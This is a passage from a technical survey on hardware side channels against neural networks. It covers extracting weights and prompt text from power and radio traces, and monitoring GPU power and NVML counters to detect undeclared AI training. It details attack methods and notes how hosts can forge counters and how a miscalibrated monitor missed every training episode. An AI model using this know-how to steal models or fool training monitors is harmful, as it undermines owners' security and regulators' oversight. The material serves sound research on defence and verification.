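Nearly all the attacks described so far recover only a network's structure. The weights are harder to recover, because a convolution performs the same operations whatever its weights are. But their values do affect the signal slightly, because when a chip overwrites one stored number with another, only the bits that differ switch, and each switch draws a little current. Maia and colleagues' sensor at the power cable did not pick this up, but a probe right beside the chip can.

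### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

The usual method is correlation analysis, which came from attacks on cryptographic keys. The attacker can't read a weight off a single trace, because many other bits switch at the same moment. He records many traces with different known inputs instead, and then tests guesses:

1. Pick a candidate value for one weight.
2. For each input, calculate the number that the chip would store if the guess were right, and predict the power from its bits.
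3. Measure how closely the predictions follow the recorded signal at that moment, over all the traces.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and keep the one with the highest correlation.

One way to predict the power is to count the 1s in the stored number (its Hamming weight). Another is to count the bits that change when it replaces the previous number (the Hamming distance). Suppose the true weight is 5 and the power follows the count of 1s. For five inputs, three candidates give these predictions:

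| Candidate | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 7 | Input 12 | Input 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Without noise, candidate 5 has a correlation of 1 with the signal and candidate 6 has about −0.2. Candidate 10 fits as well as 5, since doubling a binary number adds a 0 at the end and leaves the number of 1s unchanged. Later weights usually make it possible to tell the two apart, because the chip adds each product to a running total. If the total so far is 3 and the input is 1, a weight of 5 gives 8 (binary 1000, one 1) and a weight of 10 gives 13 (1101, three 1s).

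Observing the running total also makes the attack feasible. Each output of the example layer is a sum of 576 products. An attacker who could observe only the finished sum would have to guess all 576 weights at once. If he can observe the total as it grows, he can find the first weight, use it to calculate the next total, and move on to the second. There are about 35,000 two-byte numbers between −5 and 5, so this takes 576 × 35,000, or about 20 million, guesses. He needs to know the architecture beforehand, as well as the inputs.

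### Weights from two Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA*, whose final version appeared in August 2025, applied this to two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers. The researchers removed the heat sinks, placed a probe next to capacitors near the chip, and took 10 billion readings a second. They also disassembled the GPU kernels to learn the order in which the software adds up the products. To find out when each weight affects the signal, they ran networks whose weights they had set themselves.

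*BarraCUDA* targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million weights. On the Jetson Nano, it reports extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, or about 0.2% of the network. Each parameter needed at most 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, the attack extracted 316 parameters from the first layer, or 0.006% of the network, with at most 3 million traces.

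The Orin Nano used one-byte integers, and its GPU multiplies four pairs of them and adds the results in a single instruction. In most layers, the stored total therefore depends on four unknown weights, which have 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. The first layer avoided this problem because its input had only one channel. For later layers, the attacker would have to test all the combinations or find inputs that set three of the four values multiplied by the weights to zero.

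### Tensor Cores and a metre of air

Most software for language models uses Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. *BarraCUDA* did not cover them, but in *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked them on the Orin Nano. They used infrared photographs of the structures inside the silicon to decide where to put the probe.

A Tensor Core does many multiplications at once, which would seem to hide each one among the others. But in this case 16 of them used the same weight with different inputs. Kraken adds up the predicted bit changes of all 16:

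P = Σ HD(old totalᵢ, new totalᵢ), for i = 1 to 16

HD is the Hamming distance. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the power of a single thread and treated that of the others as noise. *Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Horvath and colleagues give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, both far fewer than the millions used in *BarraCUDA*. A network reuses the same weight at other positions in the image, and by combining three of these uses, they found one weight after about 10,000 traces. In all these tests, they chose inputs so that only one weight at a time affected the total.

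Horvath and colleagues then tried an antenna on a much larger GPU, an RTX 4090 running the language model Llama 3.2 1B, from up to 100 centimetres away and behind glass. ModelSpy had used emissions that follow memory traffic, but they tuned to the GPU's core clock, which they expected to carry more information about the numbers.

Horvath and colleagues assumed that they already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates, once in each of three matrices, with 2 million traces. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. So they identified one weight out of more than a billion and narrowed two others to a short list. This is evidence that weights affect the signal a metre away, but not of a usable attack, and they say so. An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights would need to keep part of the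 sum fixed while varying the rest, and a language model's inputs don't allow that in any simple way.

| Attack | Target | Weights recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | EfficientNet-B0 | 9,564 parameters | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet-B0 | 316 parameters | Up to 3 million |
| Kraken, Jetson Orin Nano | Two-layer network | 288 (whole first layer) | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
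| Kraken, RTX 4090 at 100 cm | Llama 3.2 1B | 1, with seven others known | 2 million |

### Why a network is harder than a cipher

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that repeating the attack for the remaining layers won't work. Three of them also worked on both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, so the criticism comes partly from people who built the attacks.

The researchers simulated an attacker instead of measuring real hardware. The attacker sees the exact number of switching bits, without noise, so any remaining difficulty must come from the network itself. Such an attacker can recover the full key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly from a trained image classifier with eight layers and 550,000 weights.

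One reason is that rounding often erases the effect of a small change in a weight, whereas a small change in a cipher's key greatly changes the result. Among two-byte floating-point numbers, the next value after 0.5 is about 0.5005, while the next value after 8.5 is about 8.508. Suppose the running total is 8 and the input is 1. A weight of 0.5 makes the total 8.5. A weight of 0.5005 should make it 8.5005, but the chip rounds this to 8.5, so the attacker can't tell the two weights apart with that input. Qaiss and colleagues found that neighbouring candidate weights gave the same total for about half the inputs at the second weight of a sum, and for nearly all inputs towards the end of a long sum.

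The other reason is that correlation analysis needs varied data. A cipher's data keeps looking random, but a classifier gradually discards the differences between images until only the class is left, so some weights in the deeper layers receive only a few distinct values. The results also depend on the test network. *BarraCUDA* used random weights, but in the simulation, the values in such networks grew too large to store or shrank towards zero after a few layers. From the fourth or fifth convolution onward, the attack got every weight wrong. In a trained network, it recovered weights from much deeper layers, especially with real images as inputs.

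A thief may be satisfied with a copy that works as well as the original, and rounding then helps him, because weights that give the same totals are interchangeable. This took far fewer noise-free traces:

| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

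Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth does seem to matter more than size, but the exponential growth is less certain. Within VGG-11, the number of traces needed roughly doubled with each layer, from 500 for the second to 5,000 for the fifth. At that rate the eleventh layer would need about 300,000, yet 20,000 were enough to produce a copy that matched the original's accuracy. They did not test a transformer, so this trend can't give a reliable figure for a language model.

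Noise makes weights harder to recover. To estimate a realistic level, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted the noise in their simulation until its results resembled *BarraCUDA*'s. This gave a standard deviation of 850, on a scale where one switching bit counts as 1 and the signal can't exceed 16. With random weights and 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's. But they had followed *BarraCUDA* in using the true values of earlier weights at every step, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so mistakes couldn't affect later guesses. When they stopped using the true values and attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's, or about 5 out of 288.

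This is strong evidence against extrapolating from the first layer to a whole network, but it doesn't rule out better attacks. The noise level is an estimate from *BarraCUDA*, and Kraken has since considerably reduced the number of traces needed. The simulations covered only floating-point weights, and Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integer weights, which Kraken attacked, may be easier to recover. An attacker could also keep the first layers recovered and retrain the rest, which in their tests took less training data than starting from scratch.

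### One weight at a time

Suppose all these problems went away and only the computation remained. *BarraCUDA* needed about six minutes on a desktop GPU to find each two-byte weight once the traces were ready. At that rate, the 9,564 parameters from the Jetson Nano would take 40 days. Larger models would take much longer, even if the work could be divided perfectly:

| Weights | One GPU | 10,000 GPUs |
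|---|---|---|
| 5.3 million (EfficientNet-B0) | 60 years | 2 days |
| 1.2 billion (Llama 3.2 1B) | 14,000 years | 17 months |
| 70 billion | 800,000 years | 80 years |

The time should fall roughly in proportion to the number of traces. If an attacker needed 100,000 traces instead of 20 million, the model with 70 billion weights would take 4,000 years on one GPU, or about 35 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $100 million. Horvath and colleagues put the cost of training a model at up to tens of millions of dollars. The attacker would also have to store 100 terabytes of traces, assuming that each run of the model takes a tenth of a second and that recording 10 billion one-byte readings a second produces a gigabyte per trace.

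Stealing a customized model might be more realistic. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker who knows the public model needs only the additional weights. For 20 million weights, the same calculation gives 10,000 GPU-hours, or about $30,000. Cost would then no longer be the obstacle, but nobody has yet shown that the attack works on a language model at close range.

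The measurements would also be difficult. *BarraCUDA* predicts that a large GPU might need a separate probe for each busy multiprocessor, and an A100 has 108 multiprocessors under its heat sink.

### Text from the choice of experts

A user's text contains much less information than a model's weights, and some of it leaks through timing alone. In Kraken's recordings of the RTX 4090, each generated token appears as a separate block of activity, so an observer can count the tokens. Recovering the words requires a signal that changes with the content.

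Mixture-of-experts models may reveal information about prompts, as Gu and colleagues showed when they told 20 known prompts apart. In each layer of these models, a router picks a few of many subnetworks, called experts, to process each token. *MoEcho* (2025), an attack by Ding, Xu and colleagues, goes further and recovers users' inputs and the model's responses. It uses four side channels in the processor or GPU that show when and where experts run. The researchers took these measurements on their own servers, from the hardware's shared resources and counters rather than a power or radio probe. On NVIDIA GPUs, the attack needs access to performance counters, which NVIDIA's restrictions are meant to control.

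Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked how much text an attacker who knew the router's choices could recover. They took these choices directly from the model and did not measure a side channel.

The model, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and the router picks four experts per layer. There are 35,960 ways to choose four out of 32, which is about 15 bits per layer and 363 bits over all the layers. Since the router uses some combinations more than others, the measured total was at most 206 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits, so the expert choices can carry more than enough information to do it.

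Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model in 32-token pieces and trained decoders to turn the choices back into text. A simple network that decoded one token at a time got 63.1% of tokens right, while a transformer that decoded all 32 together got 91.2% right on new text. Replacing some of the choices with random ones lowered accuracy, but the decoder could still recover some text.

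A physical probe would have trouble supplying those choices separately for each token, as the decoder requires, because a model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. If 32 tokens each go to four of 32 experts, and the router spreads them evenly, the chance that a given expert stays idle is (28/32)³², or 1.4%. Nearly every expert is therefore busy, and the observer would see at best how much work each one did. The same happens when a server generates answers for many users at once. The choices would be easiest to observe when the model generates one answer at a time, or when the experts sit on different GPUs and the observer can watch each GPU. Nuriyev and Kulp mention power and radio measurements as plausible ways to obtain the choices, but the 91.2% does not measure how well these would work.

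### Words from a Raspberry Pi

Physical measurements have recovered text from a much smaller computer. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU rather than a GPU. Some people run a model locally to keep medical or legal questions private, and the attack tests whether this protects them from someone who can get close to the device.

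The probe recorded the last step in generating each token. By this step, the model has summarized the text so far in a list of 2,048 numbers called the hidden state. To score each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per token. This multiplication took 22.5 milliseconds on the Pi.

Alhalawani and colleagues had the model output "hello" followed by one of 50 words, mostly about health, such as "cancer" or "depression". They collected 2,415 traces per word and converted each into an image of its frequencies over time. An image classifier correctly identified the word in 97.2% of new traces, compared with 2% for guessing. Similar networks given the raw signal were only 5% to 7% accurate.

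This is closed-set identification again, and the classifier confidently matched some unfamiliar medical words to words on its list. To identify words outside the list, Alhalawani and colleagues trained another network to estimate the hidden state from the trace, then multiplied the estimate by the model's public matrix to rank all 128,256 tokens. For the 50 familiar words, the right token ranked first in 94.3% of traces. For 25 words that were not in the training data, it ranked in the first 100 in 67% of traces and never in the first five. For unfamiliar words, the signal therefore gives a good idea of the subject but does not identify the word.

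The hidden state also depends on the prompt, so they trained a third network to reconstruct the prompt from it. The reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7% of cases. This is limited evidence of prompt recovery, because every test prompt was the same instruction to say "hello" and the keyword, so anyone who recognizes the output word already knows the only part that varies. The network produced a fair paraphrase of an instruction whose wording it had not seen in training, but the test doesn't show whether it could tell one user's question from another's.

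The laboratory conditions also helped. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and a signal from the board marked the start and end of the last step. Alhalawani and colleagues think an attacker could find these points from the trace itself, and could record training data in several sessions to allow for changing conditions. They leave GPUs to future work. An A100 would take about 0.26 milliseconds to read the same matrix as two-byte numbers, with thousands of threads working on it at once. The Pi needed nearly 90 times as long for the whole step.

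## Telling training from inference by a GPU's power draw

An agreement to limit the training of large AI models would require someone outside the company to tell whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else, but not to recover layers, weights or prompts. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order that, from October 2023 to January 2025, made developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator enforcing such a rule would need a way to find unreported runs.

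Telling training from inference is a much coarser problem than the ones the attackers tried to solve. Classifying a trace as training, inference or non-AI computing takes at most 1.6 bits of information, whereas specifying the layer sequence of a 100-layer network takes about 232 bits.

### Power during training and inference

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference (using a model to answer requests). During fine-tuning, each forward pass produces a short burst of high power, and each backward pass produces a longer, more uneven stretch. Power drops when training pauses to save a copy of the model. During inference, power is high while the model processes the prompts and lower while it generates the answers, because memory then limits its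 speed.

Power can rise and fall regularly during both training and inference, so a regular cycle alone doesn't identify training. In serving tests with a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started together and finished at about the same time, then new ones replaced them and the pattern repeated. Average power isn't a reliable sign either, because both kinds of work draw more power as the load grows, up to the GPU's limit. Beyond that limit, extra work takes longer.

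Training has two phases that inference lacks, the backward pass and the optimizer update. The backward pass is hard to distinguish from more inference because it consists largely of the same kind of matrix products. The optimizer update is easier to recognize because it mostly moves data, but it takes up only a small part of each training step.

Take a model with 4 billion two-byte weights, training on eight texts of 512 tokens at a time on an A100, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on such numbers. The forward pass needs about two operations per weight for each token. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. Its update therefore reads four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes three:

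| Phase | Work | Ideal time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 33 trillion operations | 105 ms |
| Backward pass | 66 trillion operations | 210 ms |
| Optimizer update | 56 gigabytes of memory traffic | 27 ms |

The update takes about 8% of this ideal step. *Demystifying BERT* (2021) reports a similar share, 7% to 20%, for an optimizer called LAMB.

### Seventeen language models on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the supply current of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, with a Rogowski coil. This is a loop of wire around the cable that responds to changes in the current. The coil registered only fluctuations faster than about 34 a second, so their classifier had no information about average power.

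They made 930 recordings of five seconds each, at nearly 10 million readings a second:

| Workload | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Training (17 models, three methods, ten runs each) | 510 |
| Inference (17 models, ten runs each) | 170 |
| Non-AI computing (25 workloads, ten runs each) | 250 |

The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters. The non-AI workloads included sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU.

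Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each recording to 30 numbers. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is spread over different frequencies, and eight describe how it behaves over time, such as the share of the recording in which it is quiet. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, separated AI from non-AI work, and a second forest then separated training from inference. On models absent from the training data, the two forests together were 97% accurate, compared with 55% for always answering "training", and their F1 score averaged 0.955 over the three classes.

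The weight update made training recognizable because the signal weakened while it ran. Limited memory bandwidth is one likely reason. Another is probably that the probe's coil detects only changes in current, and the current is steadier during the update. The GPU keeps switching between kernels that draw different currents during the forward and backward passes, while the update repeats the same few operations on one block of weights after another.

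A short update can have little effect on numbers that describe a whole five-second recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the quiet spell directly and measures its depth:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of signal strength) / (median signal strength)

If the fluctuations normally measure 1 ampere and fall to 0.3 amperes during the update, the depth is 0.7. The depth stays near 0 if the recording contains only forward and backward passes. An idle GPU's signal also goes quiet, but what remains is mainly high-frequency noise, so the rule applies only if more than half of the signal's power during the quiet spell lies below 10 kilohertz. The researchers set the minimum depth just high enough that the rule labelled none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings as training. This guaranteed that the rule would raise no false alarms on those recordings,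 so their absence is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

Gargiulo and Kulp made the verifier's task easier by ensuring that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A training run with steps longer than five seconds would need longer recordings. When many GPUs train one model together, each may update only its own share of the weights, which would shorten the low-power period during the update.

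The inference recordings covered only prompt processing. This made the comparison strict, since training and inference ran the same forward passes with the same batch size. But a server also spends a lot of time generating answers, and the 97% figure doesn't apply to that time.

### Discarding most of the readings

Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the analysis at lower sampling rates. These are some of the results:

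| Readings per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% |
| 610,000 | 96.8% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Accuracy was lower at 76,000 readings a second than at 38,000, so some of the variation is probably noise.

The high sampling rate adds little because the current contains few fast changes. Measuring a fluctuation requires at least two readings per cycle, so 38,000 readings a second capture frequencies up to 19 kilohertz. In inference and every phase of training, at least 98.5% of the signal's power typically lay below 20 kilohertz. The phases differed most below 200 hertz.

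The sampling rate matters for monitoring a whole data centre. With two bytes per reading, 10,000 probes would produce 195 gigabytes a second at the full rate but only about 0.8 gigabytes a second at the lowest, which a single computer could store.

The accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson reanalysed the published recordings at 200,000 readings a second, using 25 similar features, and got 90.8%. Gargiulo and Kulp reported about 95% to 96% at comparable sampling rates, so the lower rate doesn't explain the difference. The result seems to depend on which features the analyst chooses and how they filter the signal.

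### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used far fewer readings, taking nine counters from NVML once a second: GPU and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They collected 1,404 runs, or about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to NVIDIA's B200. A random forest applied to 30-second windows told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

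At this rate, the classifier can't follow individual updates. Faster polling would help only up to a point, because NVIDIA's power sensor provides a new value about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). Yang and Adámek (2023) also found, in *Part-time Power Measurements*, that the sensor on the A100 and H100 measures power during only 25% of the running time. If that means 25 milliseconds out of every 100, a 27-millisecond update could fall entirely within the unmeasured 75.

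The classifier therefore has to use signals that change more slowly, as Energon did when it recognized transformers from seven readings a second. One such signal is memory use. With Adam and two-byte numbers, training a model with 4 billion weights takes 32 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and running averages, while inference takes only 8 gigabytes for the weights. Both also need memory for intermediate results, so the difference isn't always this clear.

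Rahman and Tajdari emphasize energy because the backward pass makes training on a token take about three times as much energy as reading it, and no software can avoid that. The argument is sound if the number of tokens is known, but the counters don't measure it. An inference server could use as much energy as a training run by reading three times as many tokens.

How well the classifier works on a new type of GPU depends on the hardware in its training data:

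| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One type of data-centre GPU | Another data-centre type | Consistently above 90% |
| One type of consumer GPU | A data-centre type | Often below 50% |
| Eight types | The ninth type | 99.4% to 100% |

Consumer cards probably make poor training data because they have much less memory and different power limits. Training on eight GPU types nearly eliminated the problem. This is encouraging because attacks that reconstruct layers lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar hardware. But the figures in the last row cover only ordinary workloads, and many of the same programs had run on the other eight types. When Rahman and Tajdari instead held back one workload at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%.

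Detection falls for some kinds of disguised training, both in this study and in Gargiulo and Kulp's.

### Modelling only the declared work

Both classifiers learned from labelled examples of training, so the verifier has to anticipate what prohibited work will look like. Kimpson instead modelled only the work that the operator had declared, and treated anything that looked different as suspicious.

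He used the same kind of probe on the same type of GPU, took about 200,000 readings a second, and recorded for 23.4 hours in all. For the declared work, a small language model with 168 million parameters processed prompts, generated text or was idle.

The detector is an isolation forest. It repeatedly splits the recordings' five-second windows at random values of randomly chosen features until each window is alone. A window that differs from the rest is alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the threshold on separate recordings of declared work, so that 5% of their windows would exceed it. The monitor examined a new window every second and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

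In this setting, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training. On the test day, it detected all 188 usable episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

However, the margin was small. Training windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71, against a threshold of 0.629. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, overlapping with training only in the first few seconds of each text-generation run.

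The approach also depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson used only text generation as the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which a verifier would notice immediately. Leaving idle time out of the model but keeping it in the recordings that set the threshold was a subtler mistake and did more damage. The unfamiliar idle windows scored so high that the threshold rose to 0.786, above almost every training window. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm.

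A verifier can catch this failure by occasionally running a known training job. In such a test, the working monitor flagged every window and the faulty one flagged 0.17% of them. The verifier also has to supervise the reference recordings to make sure the operator runs only the declared work during them.

One short recording is not enough either. A reference from about four minutes of text generation flagged, on average, 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. Kimpson's full reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6% on the test day. He tested a single small model, and an operator who serves many models under changing load would have to declare and record far more.

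Labelled examples of training don't solve this problem. Kimpson also rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and tested them on his own recordings. Both recognized all the undisguised training, and neither mistook text generation for training. The version trained on ordinary recordings mistook 2.4% of prompt-processing windows for training. The version that had also learned from disguised training caught more of it, but mistook every prompt-processing window for training.

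### Alarms from 10,000 GPUs

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one GPU, but a large data centre has thousands. If the same rate held for 10,000 GPUs, the verifier would receive about 1,140 false alarms an hour, or roughly one every three seconds. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would do worse without further filtering. If it wrongly flagged 3.06% of 30-second windows, it would produce about 37,000 false flags an hour across 10,000 GPUs that did no training.

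The figure of 1,140 is only a rough guide, because nearly all of the 8.8 hours was idle time. The single alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling. The other 0.475 hours were text generation and produced no alarm, which is too short a test to show much. If alarms arrive at random at a rate of F per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is:

e^(−0.475 × F)

This is still 5% when F is 6.3. So at 95% confidence, the recording can't rule out a rate of 6.3 alarms an hour on a busy GPU, or 63,000 an hour from 10,000 of them. The true rate could also be far below 1,140 an hour.

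To show with the same confidence that 10,000 GPUs together raise fewer than one false alarm an hour, a verifier would need about 30,000 GPU-hours of recordings without any alarm. A data centre of that size could record that much in three hours, but the verifier would have to know from another source that the work was honest.

Counting only alarms that several GPUs in a server raise together could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Large training runs occupy whole servers, so they should trigger alarms on several GPUs at once. Suppose each server has eight GPUs, and each GPU raises a false alarm every 8.8 hours on average, independently of the others. Two or more GPUs in the same server would then raise false alarms in the same minute about eight times an hour across the data centre. Four or more would do so less than once a year. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent,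 because one software update could change the power draw of every GPU at the same time.

An alarm also doesn't mean that anyone was training a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, and their scores looked the same as training scores. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before concluding that anyone broke the rules. An operator whose software changes every week could trigger many alarms with innocent causes, and someone would have to investigate them.

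Measuring a whole data centre at once would avoid many of these alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter outside the operator's control. GPUs that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, typically about once a second, so the power of the whole facility rises and falls with them. A program tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of training runs by operators who didn't try to hide them, and raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute observations, or about three a day for the whole site.

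However, these results come from simulated power traces, and the program detects the rhythm rather than the training itself. The simulated inference had no steady rhythm, but Wang and colleagues measured one during inference when many requests started and finished together. Such a rhythm could cause false alarms, depending on how long the answers take and how irregularly real requests arrive.

### Who controls the measurement

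The counters are already built into every GPU and are easy to read, but whether a verifier can trust them depends on who runs the machine. A cloud provider that wants to know whether a customer is training a model can read the counters itself, as long as the customer has no control over the host. Rahman and Tajdari's result applies most directly to this case.

A regulator inspecting a provider relies on readings from the provider's own software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Gargiulo and Kulp note that improving the classifier doesn't help if the readings are false.

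Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say that their result holds only if the counters are trustworthy. They call for a protected way to read the counters, signed messages to the verifier, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant ways to read the counters and verified monitoring firmware don't exist yet.

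A probe that belongs to the verifier doesn't rely on the operator's software. To change its readings, the operator has to change the current itself, which usually means changing how the GPU works and often slows it down. The readings are therefore much better evidence against a dishonest operator, but the probe is harder to deploy. Someone has to install one on every GPU and protect it from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need people on site continuously. A probe on the power cable also misses the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot, and many newer data-centre GPUs have no cable of their own. Nobody has yet shown that a classifier trained on one GPU's supply current works on other types of GPU.

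On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug that measured the whole machine. A verifier could do the same with a trusted meter at each server, so anyone faking the power readings would have to match the meter second by second. This wouldn't protect the other eight counters, and a Rogowski coil couldn't serve as the meter by itself because it can't measure a steady current.

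Even a perfectly trustworthy power reading leaves the amount of computation uncertain, because the energy an operation takes depends on the number format and the data, which a power meter doesn't measure. From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that if a verifier knew only the total energy and the declared work, the undeclared work that could go unnoticed was at least 41% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, and up to 116% in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because the undeclared work may use a faster format. Further restrictions, including the right to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, reduced it to 5.9%. Enforcing a rule based on the number of operations, like the US threshold of 10²⁶, would therefore take more than a power meter.

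## What the same measurements would reveal about a provider's customers

A verifier who puts a probe on a GPU to look for training also records the GPU's other work. In a large data centre, much of that work belongs to customers who have broken no rule. Even when the verifier correctly concludes that a customer is not training, the recording may contain much more information about that customer.

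### What each level of detail exposes

The table covers what a monitor could learn from power, radio emission and the GPU's own readings:

| What a monitor could learn | Measurement that revealed it | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| When a GPU is busy, and how hard it works | Nine NVML counters, once a second | Data-centre GPUs |
| Whether it is training | The same counters, or supply current | Data-centre GPUs |
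| Whether a model is generating text or doing something else | Supply current | Data-centre GPU (one small model on an H200) |
| Whether a model is larger or smaller than claimed | Performance counters, through a profiler | Data-centre GPU (H100) |
| Family and size of a known model | Power and temperature, seven times a second | Data-centre GPU (A40) |
| Layers and hyperparameters of an unfamiliar model | Radio, magnetic field or processor energy, 1,000 to 47,000 times a second | Other hardware only (consumer GPUs and a CPU) |
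| Some of a model's weights | Probe beside the chip, 10 billion times a second | Other hardware only (Jetson boards) |
| All the weights of a full-sized model | None | Not shown |
| Words from a known list | Probe beside the processor | Other hardware only (a Raspberry Pi) |
| Unrestricted text | None | Not shown |

The third row comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. When Kimpson's reference recordings contained only text generation, the detector flagged every idle window and every window in which the same model was processing prompts.

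A provider could also use methods that are not in the table. Timing from a neighbouring partition of an H100 identified 20 known models and 20 known prompts. DeepSniffer found layers from the profiler's counters on a K40, an old data-centre GPU.

The measurements in the top rows are the least intrusive, but they can still be commercially sensitive. A rival who learned only that a company had spent a month training on 10,000 A100s would have an upper limit on the size of its next model, because those chips can perform at most 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If a company serves a model, its hours of heavy use show how fast its business is growing.

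Weights are much safer. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, no existing side channel can recover the parameters of models with billions of weights in a scalable and predictable way, which is consistent with the results of simulations by Qaiss and colleagues. The entries in the middle of the table are harder to judge, because a monitor installed to detect training might also identify the model.

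### Is NVML telemetry private?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as privacy-preserving because their monitor does not access the weights, training data, hyperparameters or application logic. They consider this important in shared clouds, where a monitor that inspected proprietary information would face legal, operational and ethical objections.

They are right about what the monitor accesses, but privacy depends on how much someone could infer from its readings. Maia and colleagues worked out most of a network's hyperparameters from a magnetic sensor's readings, without accessing the hyperparameters directly.

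In Energon, Chaudhuri and colleagues recognized transformers from power and temperature readings alone. An observer who recognizes a public model can look up its layers and attention heads. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor also reads memory use, which should make recognition easier. For example, the two Meta language models in Energon's test have 600 million and 1.3 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight they take up about 1.2 and 2.6 gigabytes. Memory use would not reveal this difference if the serving software reserved most of the GPU's memory in advance, as vLLM normally does.

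Energon took seven power readings a second and Rahman and Tajdari took one, but this probably makes little difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues had also wanted one reading a second, but seven was the slowest rate they could manage. Their classifier must have relied mainly on average power and slow changes. If individual readings scattered randomly by 20 watts, a two-minute average would be uncertain by 0.7 watts at seven readings a second and by 1.8 watts at one. The extra uncertainty would matter only for models whose average power differs by a few watts.

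The better defence of Rahman and Tajdari's claim is that Energon's task was easy. Its classifier chose among a few known models that ran continuously from a cold start, while a customer's GPU serves irregular requests and may run a private design. Arefin and Serwadda's classifier assigned at most 41% of modified networks to the right family. The most exposed customers are therefore those who run a public model unchanged, and the measurements would reveal which model they chose.

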